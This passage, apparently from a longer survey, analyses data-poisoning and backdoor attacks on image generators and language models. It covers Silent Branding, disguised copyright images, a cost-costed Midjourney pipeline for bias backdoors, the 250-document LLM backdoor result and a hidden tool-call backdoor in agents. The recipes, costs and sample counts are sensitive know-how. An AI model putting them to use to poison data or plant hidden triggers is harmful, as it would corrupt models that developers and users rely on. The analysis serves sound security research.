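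Silent Branding assumes that the attacker uploads a complete, attractive dataset for others to download, which makes poisoning rates of 25% to 100% more realistic than they would be in a web crawl. In the tarot set, 25% is about 20 pictures. Long training helped the attacker here too, with 20 passes through the Midjourney set and 50 through the tarot cards.

The same detector selected the poisoned pictures and counted the logos in the results, so a human check is important. Human reviewers agreed with the detector on 85% of the generated pictures in which it had found a logo. If that rate holds across all settings, the 45% for a fully poisoned Midjourney set falls to about 38%. This check can't show how many logos the detector missed.

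A poisoned model can also pass the logo on to models trained on its pictures. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on pictures from the first, without selecting those that contained the logo. The effect was similar to training on a dataset whose poison rate equalled the first model's logo inclusion rate. If the earlier proportions held, the logo would fall from 45% of the first model's pictures to about 20% of the second's and 9% of a third's.

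The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. With every picture poisoned, FLUX had the lowest inclusion rates of the three models, at 23.88% on the Midjourney set and 33.88% on the tarot cards. Jang and colleagues warn against direct comparison because the designs and picture sizes differ. Still, these results don't support the idea that stronger models are always easier to attack.

### Hiding one picture inside another

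Every poisoned picture in these two attacks visibly contains part of the target. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Disguised Copyright Infringement of Latent Diffusion Models*, avoid even that, with a method closely related to Nightshade's. To make each disguise, they alter an unrelated base picture until its encoded features nearly match the target's, by solving

minimise α · D₁(x_b, x_d) + D₂(E(x_c), E(x_d)) over x_d

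where x_b is the base picture, x_c the copyrighted target, x_d the disguise and E the model's fixed image encoder. D₁ measures how different two pictures look, and D₂ how different their encoded features are. A larger α produces a better disguise that carries less of the target.

Unlike Nightshade's attacker, Lu and colleagues want the model to reproduce one specific picture, and they don't need captions. Starting from different base pictures, they can make several disguises that look unrelated but all teach the model that picture.

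The tests used three or four disguises at a time with textual inversion, a method that learns an embedding for a new word from a few pictures and leaves the model unchanged. In the easiest test, the method learned a symbol from disguises that looked like photographs of a water bottle. Each disguise only had to hide the symbol, because its target was the same bottle photograph with the symbol added. In other tests, the method learned Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* or the style of *The Starry Night*.

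Three or four poisoned pictures are far fewer than 118, but they made up the user's entire training set, a poison rate of 100%. The textual-inversion results are also example pictures, not success rates. Like Nightshade, the method depends on the attacker knowing the encoder.

This type of attack doesn't suit every target either. Jang and colleagues report that it reproduces one fixed picture, which is useless for a logo that should appear in many settings. When they used varied target pictures instead, the attack either failed or badly reduced image quality. This result agrees with Shan and colleagues' reasons for wanting consistent reference pictures.

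### Why some targets are much easier than others

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the disguise attack with new pictures. The team includes all of the researchers behind the original attack. They tried to hide the style of *The Starry Night* in a watercolour version of the same scene. This worked, but the style faded as they blurred the watercolour, and with strong blurring the model learned nothing useful. The attack also failed when they chose a target in the same style but with a much simpler layout.

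These are only a few examples, but the same study has much more data on image classifiers. In 900 attacks on pictures of planes, with eight trials of each, the average success rate was 79%. Of these attacks, 59% succeeded in every trial, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of their trials.

The amount of poison an attack needs can depend heavily on its target. Xu and colleagues compared pictures that clean classifiers almost always recognise correctly, which are hard to attack, with pictures that they often get wrong. Poisoning 5% of the training set gave a 72.5% success rate on the hard targets, while poisoning 0.1% gave 70% on the easy ones. The hard targets therefore took fifty times as much poison for a similar success rate. That ratio may not apply to image generators, but it is a good reason to distrust any single number for how many samples an attack needs.

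SilentBadDiffusion also works better on some pictures than on others. Yang and colleagues found that some pictures have elements too large to hide in a new scene or too small for the model to learn. The attack did far worse on emoji, pictures from the *Naruto* series and photographs of birds. Yang and colleagues left these out of their main results, so the published averages come from collections that suit the method.

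How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can choose the target. A picture agency that wants grounds for a lawsuit can search its archive for the easiest target and may do better than the averages suggest, but a company with one logo has to use it.

### What the attacker does instead of collecting pictures

These methods greatly reduce the number of original images an attacker needs, but they make each poisoned sample harder to produce. An attacker using SilentBadDiffusion runs six models to describe, cut out, caption, repaint and check the elements of one picture. An attacker using Silent Branding trains two models before editing the first picture. The disguise attack needs only the victim's encoder, but Lu and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 optimisation steps for each disguise.

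The poison counts also leave out failed attempts. If, hypothetically, one edit in three passed the checks, 3,000 poisoned pictures would take 9,000 attempts. Jang and colleagues found that gentler, stealthier edits preserve more of the original picture but fail to insert the logo more often, so they need more retries.

Checking the poisoned pictures matters more when they all come from one original. If the attacker's editing model draws a logo's eyes slightly wrong, every poisoned picture may repeat the mistake, and the victim's model will then learn it from thousands of samples. A second photograph of the real logo could expose the error, but an attacker with only one image has to rely on that image and on a detector that may miss small details.

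## How much does it cost to generate a poisoned dataset?

Turning one logo into thousands of samples takes several specialised models, but an attacker can buy the pictures when a commercial image service can already draw the target. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*, estimate that such an attack costs $10 to $15. That is reasonable for the poisoned pictures, but the attack needs other things too.

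### Adding a detail that the user didn't ask for

The attacker in this study wants the model to follow the prompt but also add something to the image, such as a red collar in every picture of a running dog. A user who asks for a running dog gets one, and has no particular reason to be suspicious of the collar. The trigger is the combination of two ordinary words, here "dog" and "running", and neither should have any effect alone. Because the words are ordinary, users can activate the backdoor by accident.

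Naseh and colleagues call the added detail a bias. They tested six, including Einstein in a top hat, a bald president in a red tie and a dark-skinned doctor. They suggest that an attacker could use the same technique for hidden advertising, by dressing people in one brand's T-shirt, or for political propaganda.

The poisoned samples are clean-label because each caption accurately describes its picture, though it omits the added detail. Silent Branding relies on a similar omission, but in this attack the two-word trigger limits the effect to a small group of prompts.

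### Why the attacker doesn't collect pictures from the web

Naseh and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a large public set of captioned web pictures, for pictures an attacker could use. They counted the captions that contained both triggers, then counted how many of the matching pictures also showed the bias. Across five combinations, they found between 7 and 1,873 captions. The attack uses 400 pictures, but they found only 58 suitable ones for the most common bias, 20 for the next, and one or none for each of the other three. Web pictures may also be of poor quality, and some of the links no longer work because the domain names have expired.

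This count somewhat overstates the shortage because it includes only pictures whose existing captions contain both triggers, and an attacker can write new captions. For example, it would exclude a photograph of a running dog in a red collar captioned "Bella at the beach", but an attacker could recaption the photograph and use it. Zhai and colleagues edited captions in this way for one of their backdoors. Searching by image content would probably find many more pictures of old people and female professors. It would help less with Einstein in a top hat, since few such pictures exist.

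### Ordering the pictures instead

The attacker produces the poisoned samples with a language model and an image service:

1. GPT-4 writes short, varied prompts that contain both triggers and the bias, such as a running dog with a red collar on a beach.
2. GPT-4 rewrites each prompt in the style that users of the image service Midjourney prefer, which improves the pictures.
3. Midjourney generates a picture from each prompt.
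4. CLIP scores how well each picture matches its text. The attacker discards pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3, the threshold that LAION-400M's curators used.
5. The attacker deletes the bias from the text, so that the caption mentions a running dog but no collar.

The attacker adds the Midjourney pictures to the dataset unaltered as surrogates, so they don't have to be tailored to an image encoder. Nightshade attackers, by contrast, compute pixel changes on an open model and rely on those changes also working on the victim's model. Naseh and colleagues do assume that the attacker knows what type of model the victim has, in order to test the attack on it.

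The paper is inconsistent about the order of the last two steps. The formal algorithm scores the full text and then deletes the bias, while the written description puts the deletion first. The order matters because a developer's filter would check only the shortened caption, which leaves out something prominent in the picture. An acceptance rate measured on the full text might therefore be too high.

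The dataset also needs clean samples. If a model trains only on running dogs with red collars, it may add collars to sleeping dogs and running children. The attacker therefore adds 400 pictures without the bias for each trigger on its own. Adding more clean samples made the bias appear less often when only one trigger was present.

### How often the bias appeared

Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on these samples, making 50 passes through the dataset for SDXL. To test each bias, they generated 1,000 pictures from a single short prompt and another 6,000 from 300 prompts of different lengths, with 20 pictures per prompt.

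| Bias | Model in varied test | One prompt, poisoned | 300 prompts, poisoned | 300 prompts, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald president in a red tie | SDXL | 88.6% | 64.6% | 12.0% |
| Old Chinese person | SDXL | 100% | 68.8% | 43.9% |
| Female professor | SDXL | 99.4% | 68.5% | 8.6% |
| President near a yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2 | 100% | 50.2% | 13.5% |
| Dark-skinned doctor | Stable Diffusion 2 | 100% | 80.8% | 18.2% |
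| Einstein in a top hat | Stable Diffusion 2 | 74.3% | 47.4% | 6.9% |

The single-prompt results don't include rates for clean models, so it is hard to know how much of a 100% rate comes from the attack. The varied test is better evidence because it includes them. On average, the bias appeared in about 63% of the poisoned models' pictures and 17% of the clean models'.

The clean rate matters most for the old Chinese person, because the clean model already drew one in 44% of pictures and the attack added only 25 percentage points. For the female professor, the attack added 60 points to reach almost the same final rate.

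The varied test may still overstate how well the attack works. Naseh and colleagues couldn't find enough real prompts that contained both triggers, so they had GPT-4 write all the test prompts. GPT-4 had also written the prompts behind the training pictures, and real users might phrase theirs differently. The drop from about 94% with one prompt to 63% with varied prompts shows that wording makes a big difference.

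Naseh and colleagues used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to classify whether each picture showed the bias, and compared its answers with human judgements on 500 pictures. The two agreed on 97.6% for the doctor and 90.4% for Einstein. For Einstein, both gave an overall bias rate of 73.4%, so LLaVA must have made about as many false positives as false negatives. For the doctor, the researchers asked LLaVA whether the picture contained a dark-skinned person, so a dark-skinned patient could count as a success for both the clean model and the poisoned one.

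The poisoned models' pictures matched their prompts about as well as the clean models' did, as measured by CLIP. This is expected of an attack that adds details without removing anything the user asked for. This result doesn't show that the pictures look equally good.

The attack was less successful at making the bias depend on both triggers. For the female professor, one of the two words alone raised the rate from 14.7% to 59.7%, close to the 68.5% with both. This was almost a single-word backdoor, which more users would activate and a developer would be more likely to discover. A single trigger had less effect for the other biases, and prompts with neither trigger were almost unaffected.

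### Newer models and other attacks

The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture from the earlier models:

| Bias | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Bald president in a red tie | 51.9% | 3.0% |
| Old Chinese person | 62.2% | 42.5% |
| Female professor | 61.7% | 6.6% |
| Dark-skinned doctor | 49.3% | 26.9% |
| Einstein in a top hat | 65.0% | 1.5% |

Results for individual biases changed a lot between models. The gain for the doctor fell from 63 points on Stable Diffusion 2 to 22 on Stable Diffusion 3, while the gain for Einstein rose from 41 to 63. But the method doesn't depend on the old design.

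Naseh and colleagues also tried to produce the same biases with Nightshade, using 400 samples per bias. Its success rate ranged from 1.4% to 26.6%, and for four of the five biases it was below the clean model's rate in the varied test. Nightshade works best when the two concepts are very different, as Shan and colleagues had observed. A dog with a collar looks much like a dog without one, so hiding the first inside the second gives the model little new to learn.

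Rickrolling the Artist, the text-encoder attack that served as a baseline for BadRDM, did much better. It scored between 70% and 96% on four of the five biases, matching or beating the generated dataset's results in the varied test, but only 15% on Einstein in a top hat. Naseh and colleagues attribute the low score to the attack's reliance on a fixed set of existing pictures. The comparison suggests that generated data is most valuable for unusual targets and for attackers who can't alter the text encoder, since those who can may not need to buy pictures.

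### Dilution and further training

An attacker who posts samples online can't choose how much other data the developer adds. To simulate this, Naseh and colleagues mixed the same 400 poisoned and 400 clean samples for each trigger into datasets of 10,000, 20,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs, which lowered the poison rate from 4% to 0.2%. They tested the doctor and Einstein cases. Even at 0.2%, the bias appeared much more often than in the clean model.

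The poison probably remained effective because the rest of the data contained hardly any competing examples. The additional pairs came from a collection of Midjourney prompts and pictures. In an early version of the paper, *Injecting Bias in Text-To-Image Models via Composite-Trigger Backdoors* (2024), Naseh and colleagues searched about 7 million of these prompts for the triggers. They found the two trigger words for the doctor together three times, and those for Einstein twice. At that frequency, a random sample of 200,000 prompts would usually contain neither combination. This is an extreme case of the concept sparsity that Nightshade exploits.

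Some of these counts look too low. For the female professor, one trigger appeared in 2,399 prompts and the other in 14% of all prompts. If the words were unrelated, they would occur together about 336 times (2,399 × 0.14), but the table lists zero, so the search may have missed some prompts. Even if the doctor's two triggers occurred together as often as expected by chance, only about one of 200,000 prompts would contain both.

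If people rarely use the two words together, few will activate the backdoor. An attacker could choose a more common combination, but the developer's data would then contain more clean examples of it to compete with the poison, so the attack might need more poisoned examples.

The bias also persisted when Naseh and colleagues trained poisoned models further on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 clean pairs from the same Midjourney collection. It weakened as the amount of clean data grew but remained detectable even with 50,000 pairs, 125 times the number of poisoned samples. Sparsity probably explains this result too, since most of the clean pairs were unrelated to the combination under attack.

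These experiments covered fine-tuning only. Training a model from scratch was too expensive, so they don't show what 400 samples would do among billions.

### Rebuilding the $10–15 estimate

The cost of generating samples depends on four numbers:

cost = (n / a) · p + T

Here n is the number of samples the attacker wants, a is the share of generated pictures that pass the CLIP filter, p is the price of generating one picture and T is the cost of the text. About 78% of the pairs that Naseh and colleagues generated passed the filter. Rounding this to 80% gives

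400 / 0.80 = 500 pictures

At 2 to 3 cents each, 500 pictures cost $10 to $15. With the unrounded acceptance rate, the count rises to 513 pictures, which adds less than 40 cents.

The $10–15 in the paper's abstract thus matches the cost of the images alone. A draft from October 2024 puts the cost of the text at another $2.80:

$10 + $2.80 = $12.80

$15 + $2.80 = $17.80

Dividing these totals by 400 gives 3.2 to 4.5 cents per accepted sample. On the same assumptions, 1,600 poisoned samples, the most that Naseh and colleagues tested, would cost $51 to $71. They found that more poisoned samples produced a stronger bias but also more bias in response to a single trigger, so spending more can make the attack easier to notice.

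An attacker can reduce the cost by generating several pictures from each prompt. With four pictures per prompt, 125 prompts would be enough, and the text would cost about $0.70 instead of $2.80. The saving would be larger if the image service charged per request and returned four pictures each time. The images would then cost $2.50 to $3.75.

Generating four pictures from each prompt might make the attack less effective. When Naseh and colleagues varied the number of poisoned samples, they did not separate the effect of more pictures from that of more prompts. Four hundred pictures from 100 prompts contain fewer settings and less varied wording than 400 pictures from 400 prompts. The attack did much worse on varied prompts than on a single one, so the two dollars saved on text might not be worth a weaker attack.

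### Did the attacker pay for the clean samples?

The estimate covers 400 samples, but the full design uses 1,200 because it adds 400 clean samples for each of the two triggers. The paper is inconsistent about where the clean samples came from. The main text says Naseh and colleagues took them from the existing Midjourney collection, but the appendix says they generated 400 images for each trigger, as does the formal algorithm.

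If the attacker generates all of the samples, the cost of the images triples:

1,200 / 0.80 = 1,500 pictures

1,500 × $0.02 = $30

1,500 × $0.03 = $45

If the text for the clean samples costs as much as the text for the poisoned ones, the text costs $8.40 and the total is between $38.40 and $53.40. That is 9.6 to 13.4 cents per poisoned sample, three times the original figure.

An attacker can spend less than this by reusing existing pictures for the clean samples and buying only the poisoned ones. Pictures that match only one trigger are easy to find. Even the rarest trigger word in the early version's count appeared in 2,399 of the Midjourney prompts, six times as many as the attack needs. The lower estimate is therefore reasonable for someone with access to such a collection.

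### What happens when prices change

Image services charge different prices depending on the model, image size and quality, and they change those prices often. The following calculation applies the same 80% acceptance rate to a range of illustrative round-number prices, which aren't taken from any company's price list.

| Price per generated picture | 400 poisoned samples | All 1,200 samples |
|---|---|---|
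| $0.01 | $5 | $15 |
| $0.02 | $10 | $30 |
| $0.03 | $15 | $45 |
| $0.05 | $25 | $75 |
| $0.10 | $50 | $150 |
| $0.20 | $100 | $300 |

Even at 20 cents each, the images for a whole dataset would cost $300. An attacker with a suitable graphics card could also run an open model such as SDXL or FLUX and pay no fee per image. Price is therefore unlikely to stop anyone who wants a few hundred images of a common subject.

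The share of generated images that are usable could affect the total cost more than the price per image. Midjourney can easily draw a doctor or a top hat, but if only one picture in ten of a more unusual target were usable, 400 samples would take 4,000 attempts and cost $80 to $120 at the original prices. For a new company's logo, almost every attempt might fail, and the attacker would need to train an editing model, as Jang and colleagues did.

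A picture can also pass the CLIP filter without being useful. The filter measures how well the whole picture fits the whole text, so a good picture of a running dog might score above 0.3 even if Midjourney forgot the collar. The published algorithm has no separate check for the bias. If 10% of accepted pictures lacked it, an attacker who wanted 400 good ones would need

400 / (0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 556 pictures

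This would add only a dollar or two to the cost of the images, but somebody would have to find the bad ones. A vision-language model could do most of that work, as LLaVA did in the evaluation.

### Testing, labour and placement

After buying the pictures, the attacker still has to test whether they work. The published procedure does this by fine-tuning a model on the finished dataset, generating test pictures and measuring how often the bias appears. If the rate is below a threshold the attacker has chosen, the procedure reports failure, and the attacker has to change the samples or the triggers and try again. Each trial takes computing time, and each replacement set of 400 pictures costs another $10 to $15.

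Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of models and generated more than 200,000 images during their research. An attacker who copies a published recipe can avoid most of this work, but one who wants a very different bias may have to repeat some of it, because success varied a lot between biases and models.

The estimate doesn't include labour either. The attacker still has to choose the triggers, set up the programs and look at some of the results. Two hours of this work at $20 an hour would cost more than twice as much as the pictures and text together. The main advantage of the language model and the image service may be that they save the attacker a lot of time compared with searching for hundreds of photographs by hand.

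These figures also exclude the cost of getting the samples into the victim's dataset, which doesn't depend on how much the attacker spent making them.

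## How many samples, how much computing and what access does an attack need?

The cost of placing samples depends on how many have to reach the model. Many papers report this number as a poison rate, such as 1% of the training set. If success depended only on the rate, large datasets would be hard to poison, since 1% of a billion images is ten million. A larger dataset would offer no protection if success depended only on the number of samples, and it might even be easier to attack because it collects images from more sources.

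### What 250 documents did to language models

The largest experiments on this question concern text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of a computing budget, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of data. They repeated every combination with three random seeds.

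Each poisoned document had an ordinary opening, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase passed 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few for the attack to work.

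At an average of 1,680 tokens each, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens. For the smallest and largest models, that is

420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The poison rate fell more than twentyfold and the attack worked about as well.

Smaller experiments gave similar results. The researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger would switch its output from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack's success.

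A model updates its weights after each batch of samples, and the attack needed more poisoned samples when they made up a large part of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack needs a certain number of separate updates on batches containing poisoned samples. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor.

None of this is evidence about diffusion models, and two non-exhaustive searches of arXiv found no equivalent study of image generators. Such a study would require training several generators on datasets of very different sizes, each with the same number of poisoned pictures. Training the first version of Stable Diffusion cost $600,000. At that price, 72 runs would cost about $43 million, so researchers would have to use much smaller models.

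### More complicated behaviour needs more samples

A model can easily learn to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues say more complex behaviour may need more data, and two later studies of language models support this.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes an AI agent call a software tool without the user's knowledge. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned samples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples succeeded, even though 750 samples made up 49% of the smallest dataset, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned samples therefore mattered more than their share of the data here too, but the threshold was several times higher than 250. Because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold,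 this is a weaker test of whether clean data dilutes the poison than the fine-tuning experiments with Llama.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports much less success. The model had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, followed by three further stages of training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. It worked no better with 50,000 documents. At a poison rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate with 50,000 documents, it worked on 20% of prompts by the end of training.

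If the stated rates are shares of tokens, these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contained roughly as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. But 50,000 contained more than 20 times as much text as those 250 and still failed. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the results are still good evidence that 250 documents is not a general threshold, even for text.

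### When the requirement grows with the dataset

The amount of clean data probably made so little difference in Souly and colleagues' main experiments because the trigger was so unusual. If a string never occurs in clean text, a billion clean documents contain no more evidence about what should follow it than a million do. For an ordinary word such as "dog", more clean data does provide more examples.

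A rough model, which isn't from any of the papers, combines the two cases. Let N be the number of clean samples, and let r be the share of them that are relevant to the targeted prompt. Let n_min be the smallest number of poisoned samples that can teach the behaviour at all. If the poison must also equal the relevant clean samples in number, the attacker needs

n = max(n_min, r · N)

With an n_min of 100, this gives:

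| Relevant clean samples | N = 100,000 | N = 10 million | N = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.16% | 160 | 16,000 | 1,600,000 |

The 0.16% is the earlier estimate for an average Nightshade target. Requiring as many poison images as clean ones is arbitrary, and Nightshade needed only 50 optimised images against roughly 160 clean ones. But the pattern should hold at other ratios. A rare trigger needs a roughly constant number of poison images, while the number needed for a common concept eventually grows with the dataset.

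The available image results fit this pattern. When Naseh and colleagues diluted 400 poisoned samples in up to 200,000 pairs, the attack still worked, and almost none of the added captions contained both triggers. In SilentBadDiffusion, close copying followed the poison rate instead, probably because hats and sofas are common in clean pictures. All of these experiments involved fine-tuning existing models, so they don't show what happens when a model is trained from scratch.

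An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything should also need more poison for a larger dataset. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage in language models. They compared the perplexity P of poisoned and clean models on clean text and found that the relative increase roughly follows a power law:

Δ = P_poisoned / P_clean − 1 ≈ C · ε^a

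Here ε is the poison rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. To cause a chosen amount of damage Δ in a dataset of N samples, the attacker needs

n = N · (Δ / C)^(1/a)

This count is proportional to N if C and a stay the same. Both rose with model size, though, so the growth won't be exactly proportional.

The exponent a determines how quickly dilution reduces the damage. One might expect a to be 2, because a trained model is near a minimum of its loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss very little. If poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, the loss rises in proportion to ε², so halving the poison rate would cut the damage to a quarter.

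Halder and colleagues prove that this holds for smooth problems, but their trained models had exponents that weren't whole numbers. They suggest that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in the data. To show how this could change the exponent, they solve a simplified model exactly. It is a linear regression that clips extreme values, and a number q describes how rare those values are. When the number of parameters and the number of samples grow together, the exponent is

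a = q / (q + 2)

When samples become plentiful relative to parameters, it is

a = 2 − 2/q

For q = 3, these exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33. Suppose the dataset grows a hundredfold while the number of poisoned samples stays the same, so ε falls by a factor of 100. The damage then falls by a factor of about 16 if the model grows with the data, and about 460 if there is plenty of data for the model's size. In both cases, the attacker would need a hundred times as many poisoned samples to keep the damage constant.

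This theory doesn't contradict the results with 250 documents, because Halder and colleagues did not measure whether backdoors work. Nobody has tested the theory on image generators, but it suggests that collapsing a whole model, as Nightshade did by poisoning hundreds of concepts, would become harder with more clean data, even if planting a rare trigger didn't.

### Attackers who run the training themselves

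Attackers who fine-tune the model themselves use some of the fewest samples. *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 10 poisoned pairs and 3 clean ones to make a model produce a chosen target picture when the prompt contains an ordinary noun.

The attackers ask GPT-4o for a trigger that sounds natural in the prompt. They then alter the target picture slightly to make it match that prompt more closely, as measured by CLIP. This raises the similarity between target and prompt from an average of about 0.21 to between 0.67 and 0.83, compared with 0.33 for real matching pairs. Finally, they fine-tune the model on altered copies of the target, together with clean pictures for the same prompt without the trigger.

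The paper's abstract claims more than 90% success with 10 samples, but the average over all 27 combinations of model, subject and target picture is 81%. With detailed target pictures, all nine combinations of model and subject scored 100%. The average was 86% for a chessboard pattern and 58% for a plain yellow picture. Each score is based on only ten pictures.

The test was also lenient. A picture counted as a success if its CLIP similarity to the target was higher than its similarity to the clean model's picture for the untriggered prompt, so a poor copy could pass. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the models didn't reproduce detailed targets exactly. Five human raters judged how unrelated the pictures were to the triggered prompt, which doesn't show whether they resembled the target.

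Unaltered copies of the target succeeded 70% of the time for detailed pictures, so 10 samples are enough in large part because the attacker controls the training. Altering the copies mattered far more for the yellow picture, where unaltered copies never worked.

In *TooBad*, Truong and Le (2026) also assume an attacker who fine-tunes a model and then publishes it. Their main experiments use models that generate pictures without text, and the trigger is a faint pattern in the random noise from which generation starts. Someone typing a prompt into an ordinary image service therefore couldn't activate the trigger unless the service let users supply the noise.

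Earlier attacks chose a trigger arbitrarily, such as a picture of a stop sign. TooBad searches for one that already pushes the clean model towards the target, so that fine-tuning has less left to do. If x* is the target, ε the noise and δ the trigger, the search minimises the average of

‖ a_t · x* + b_t · ε − M(ε + δ, t) ‖²

The first two terms combine the target with the usual amount of noise for step t, and a_t and b_t set the proportions. M(ε + δ, t) is the partly finished picture that the clean model produces at step t when it starts from the triggered noise. Two further limits keep the trigger faint and restrict it to a fifth of the values in the noise.

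On CIFAR-10, with a picture of a hat as the target, TooBad needed far less poisoned data than two earlier attacks. The counts below assume that the attacker uses the full training set of 50,000 pictures.

| Poison rate | Poison count | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 500 | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 96% | 74% | 99% |

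A low poisoning rate is less useful to an attacker who assembles the training set than to someone posting pictures online. The first attacker can make the rate as high as they like, and people who download the finished model never see the poisoned data. A low rate still shortens the training run and does less damage to ordinary pictures.

TooBad needed a much higher poison rate on an older type of model, called a noise conditional score network. To reach a success rate of 69%, it needed a poison rate of 25%, which is 125 times the rate it needed for 68% on the standard model with the same dataset.

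### Comparing the main attacks

The next table gives one representative result for each attack. Where the attacker trains or fine-tunes something, the sample count doesn't include everything the attack needs.

| Attack | Samples | Dataset or database | Route | Access the attacker needs | Success and how researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRDM, text task | 4 | 20 million | Retrieval | Supplies the retriever and the database | 96.4%, matches the target sentence (Qwen2-VL) |
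| JOB, class task | 4 | 50,000 | Retrieval | Adds pictures and submits prompts | About 48%, shows the target class |
| Nightshade, mislabelled pictures | 750 | 100,000 | Training | Posts captioned pictures | About 85%, shows a wrong concept (CLIP) |
| Nightshade, optimised pictures | 100 | 100,000 | Training | Posts captioned pictures, has a similar image encoder | 85%, shows a wrong concept (CLIP) |
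| SilentBadDiffusion | 118 | 10,000 | Training | Adds captioned pictures | 15.67%, closely copies one picture (SSCD) |
| Silent Branding, no trigger | 750 | 3,000 | Training | Supplies the whole dataset | 10.5%, contains the logo (detector) |
| Naseh and colleagues | 400, plus 800 clean | 1,200 | Training | Adds captioned pictures, knows the type of model | 47–81%, shows the added detail (LLaVA) |
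| Dai and colleagues | 10, plus 3 clean | 13 | Training | Runs the fine-tuning | 40–100%, closer to the target than to a normal picture (CLIP) |
| TooBad | 500 | 50,000 | Training | Runs the fine-tuning, supplies the starting noise | 93%, nearly identical to one picture |

BadRDM and JOB need the fewest samples of these attacks, but BadRDM also trains a retriever on 500,000 pairs, and JOB needs write access to the database. An attacker who can only post pictures online can't use either one.

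The success rates also measure different things. Stopping a model from drawing dogs is much easier than making it reproduce one particular picture, so with roughly 100 samples each, SilentBadDiffusion's 15.67% may be a more impressive result than Nightshade's 85%.

Sample counts also hide how often the model trains on each sample. Multiplying the poison count by the number of passes through the dataset gives

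SilentBadDiffusion: 118 × 100 = 11,800

Naseh and colleagues, SDXL: 400 × 50 = 20,000

Dai and colleagues: 10 × 200 to 10 × 1,000 = 2,000 to 10,000

The attack with 10 samples therefore still exposes the model to poison thousands of times. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the model went through the data only once. A developer who makes two or three passes gives the attacker far fewer exposures than the 10-sample attack involves, although repeating a sample doesn't add variety as a new one does. An attacker can choose the number of passes only by running the training, not by posting pictures online.

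A benchmark by Lin and colleagues gives more direct evidence of how much control over training matters. It compared two attacks that add a small picture to one corner of every image the model generates when a trigger is present. BiBadDiff only poisons part of the dataset, while the version of BadT2I tested also changes the training objective. BiBadDiff succeeded 34% of the time with 850 poisoned samples, and BadT2I succeeded 99.6% of the time with 500. BiBadDiff also severely degraded the model's ordinary images (an FID of 105, compared with 21 for BadT2I, where lower is better), so part of the gap in success rates may come from a training run that went badly.

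### Computing

When an attacker only posts poisoned pictures, the victim pays for the training. The attacker pays to make the samples and perhaps to test them on their own model. At 94 seconds per picture, Nightshade takes about 2.6 hours to make 100 pictures on one graphics card.

Attackers who alter a model themselves don't need a large computer either. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 in about 3 minutes, SDXL in 10 and FLUX in 20 on a single NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor. Making 100 candidate versions of a target picture, from which they drew 10 at random, took about 45 minutes. At an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour for an H100, making the candidates and fine-tuning FLUX would together cost about $3.25.

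Truong and Le's trigger search took about 5 minutes, and 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 took roughly 2 hours. At a 5% poison rate, the attack nearly always succeeded after 3 to 5 passes, so about 7 to 12 minutes of fine-tuning would be enough. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, though, and a modern text-to-image model would take much longer.

Lin and colleagues ran five attacks on the same task, replacing dogs with cats in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They also measured how much of the rest of the prompt survived. Their results allow a fairer comparison than figures from separate papers:

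| Attack | Samples | Running time | Success (GPT-4o) | Rest of the prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 0 | 17 seconds | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| Rickrolling the Artist | 25,600 | 4.8 minutes | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| Personalisation, new word embedding | 6 | 39 minutes | 88.7% | 30.3% |
| Personalisation, new model weights | 6 | 44 minutes | 51.3% | 60.2% |
| BadT2I | 500 | 3.9 hours | 40.3% | 82.2% |

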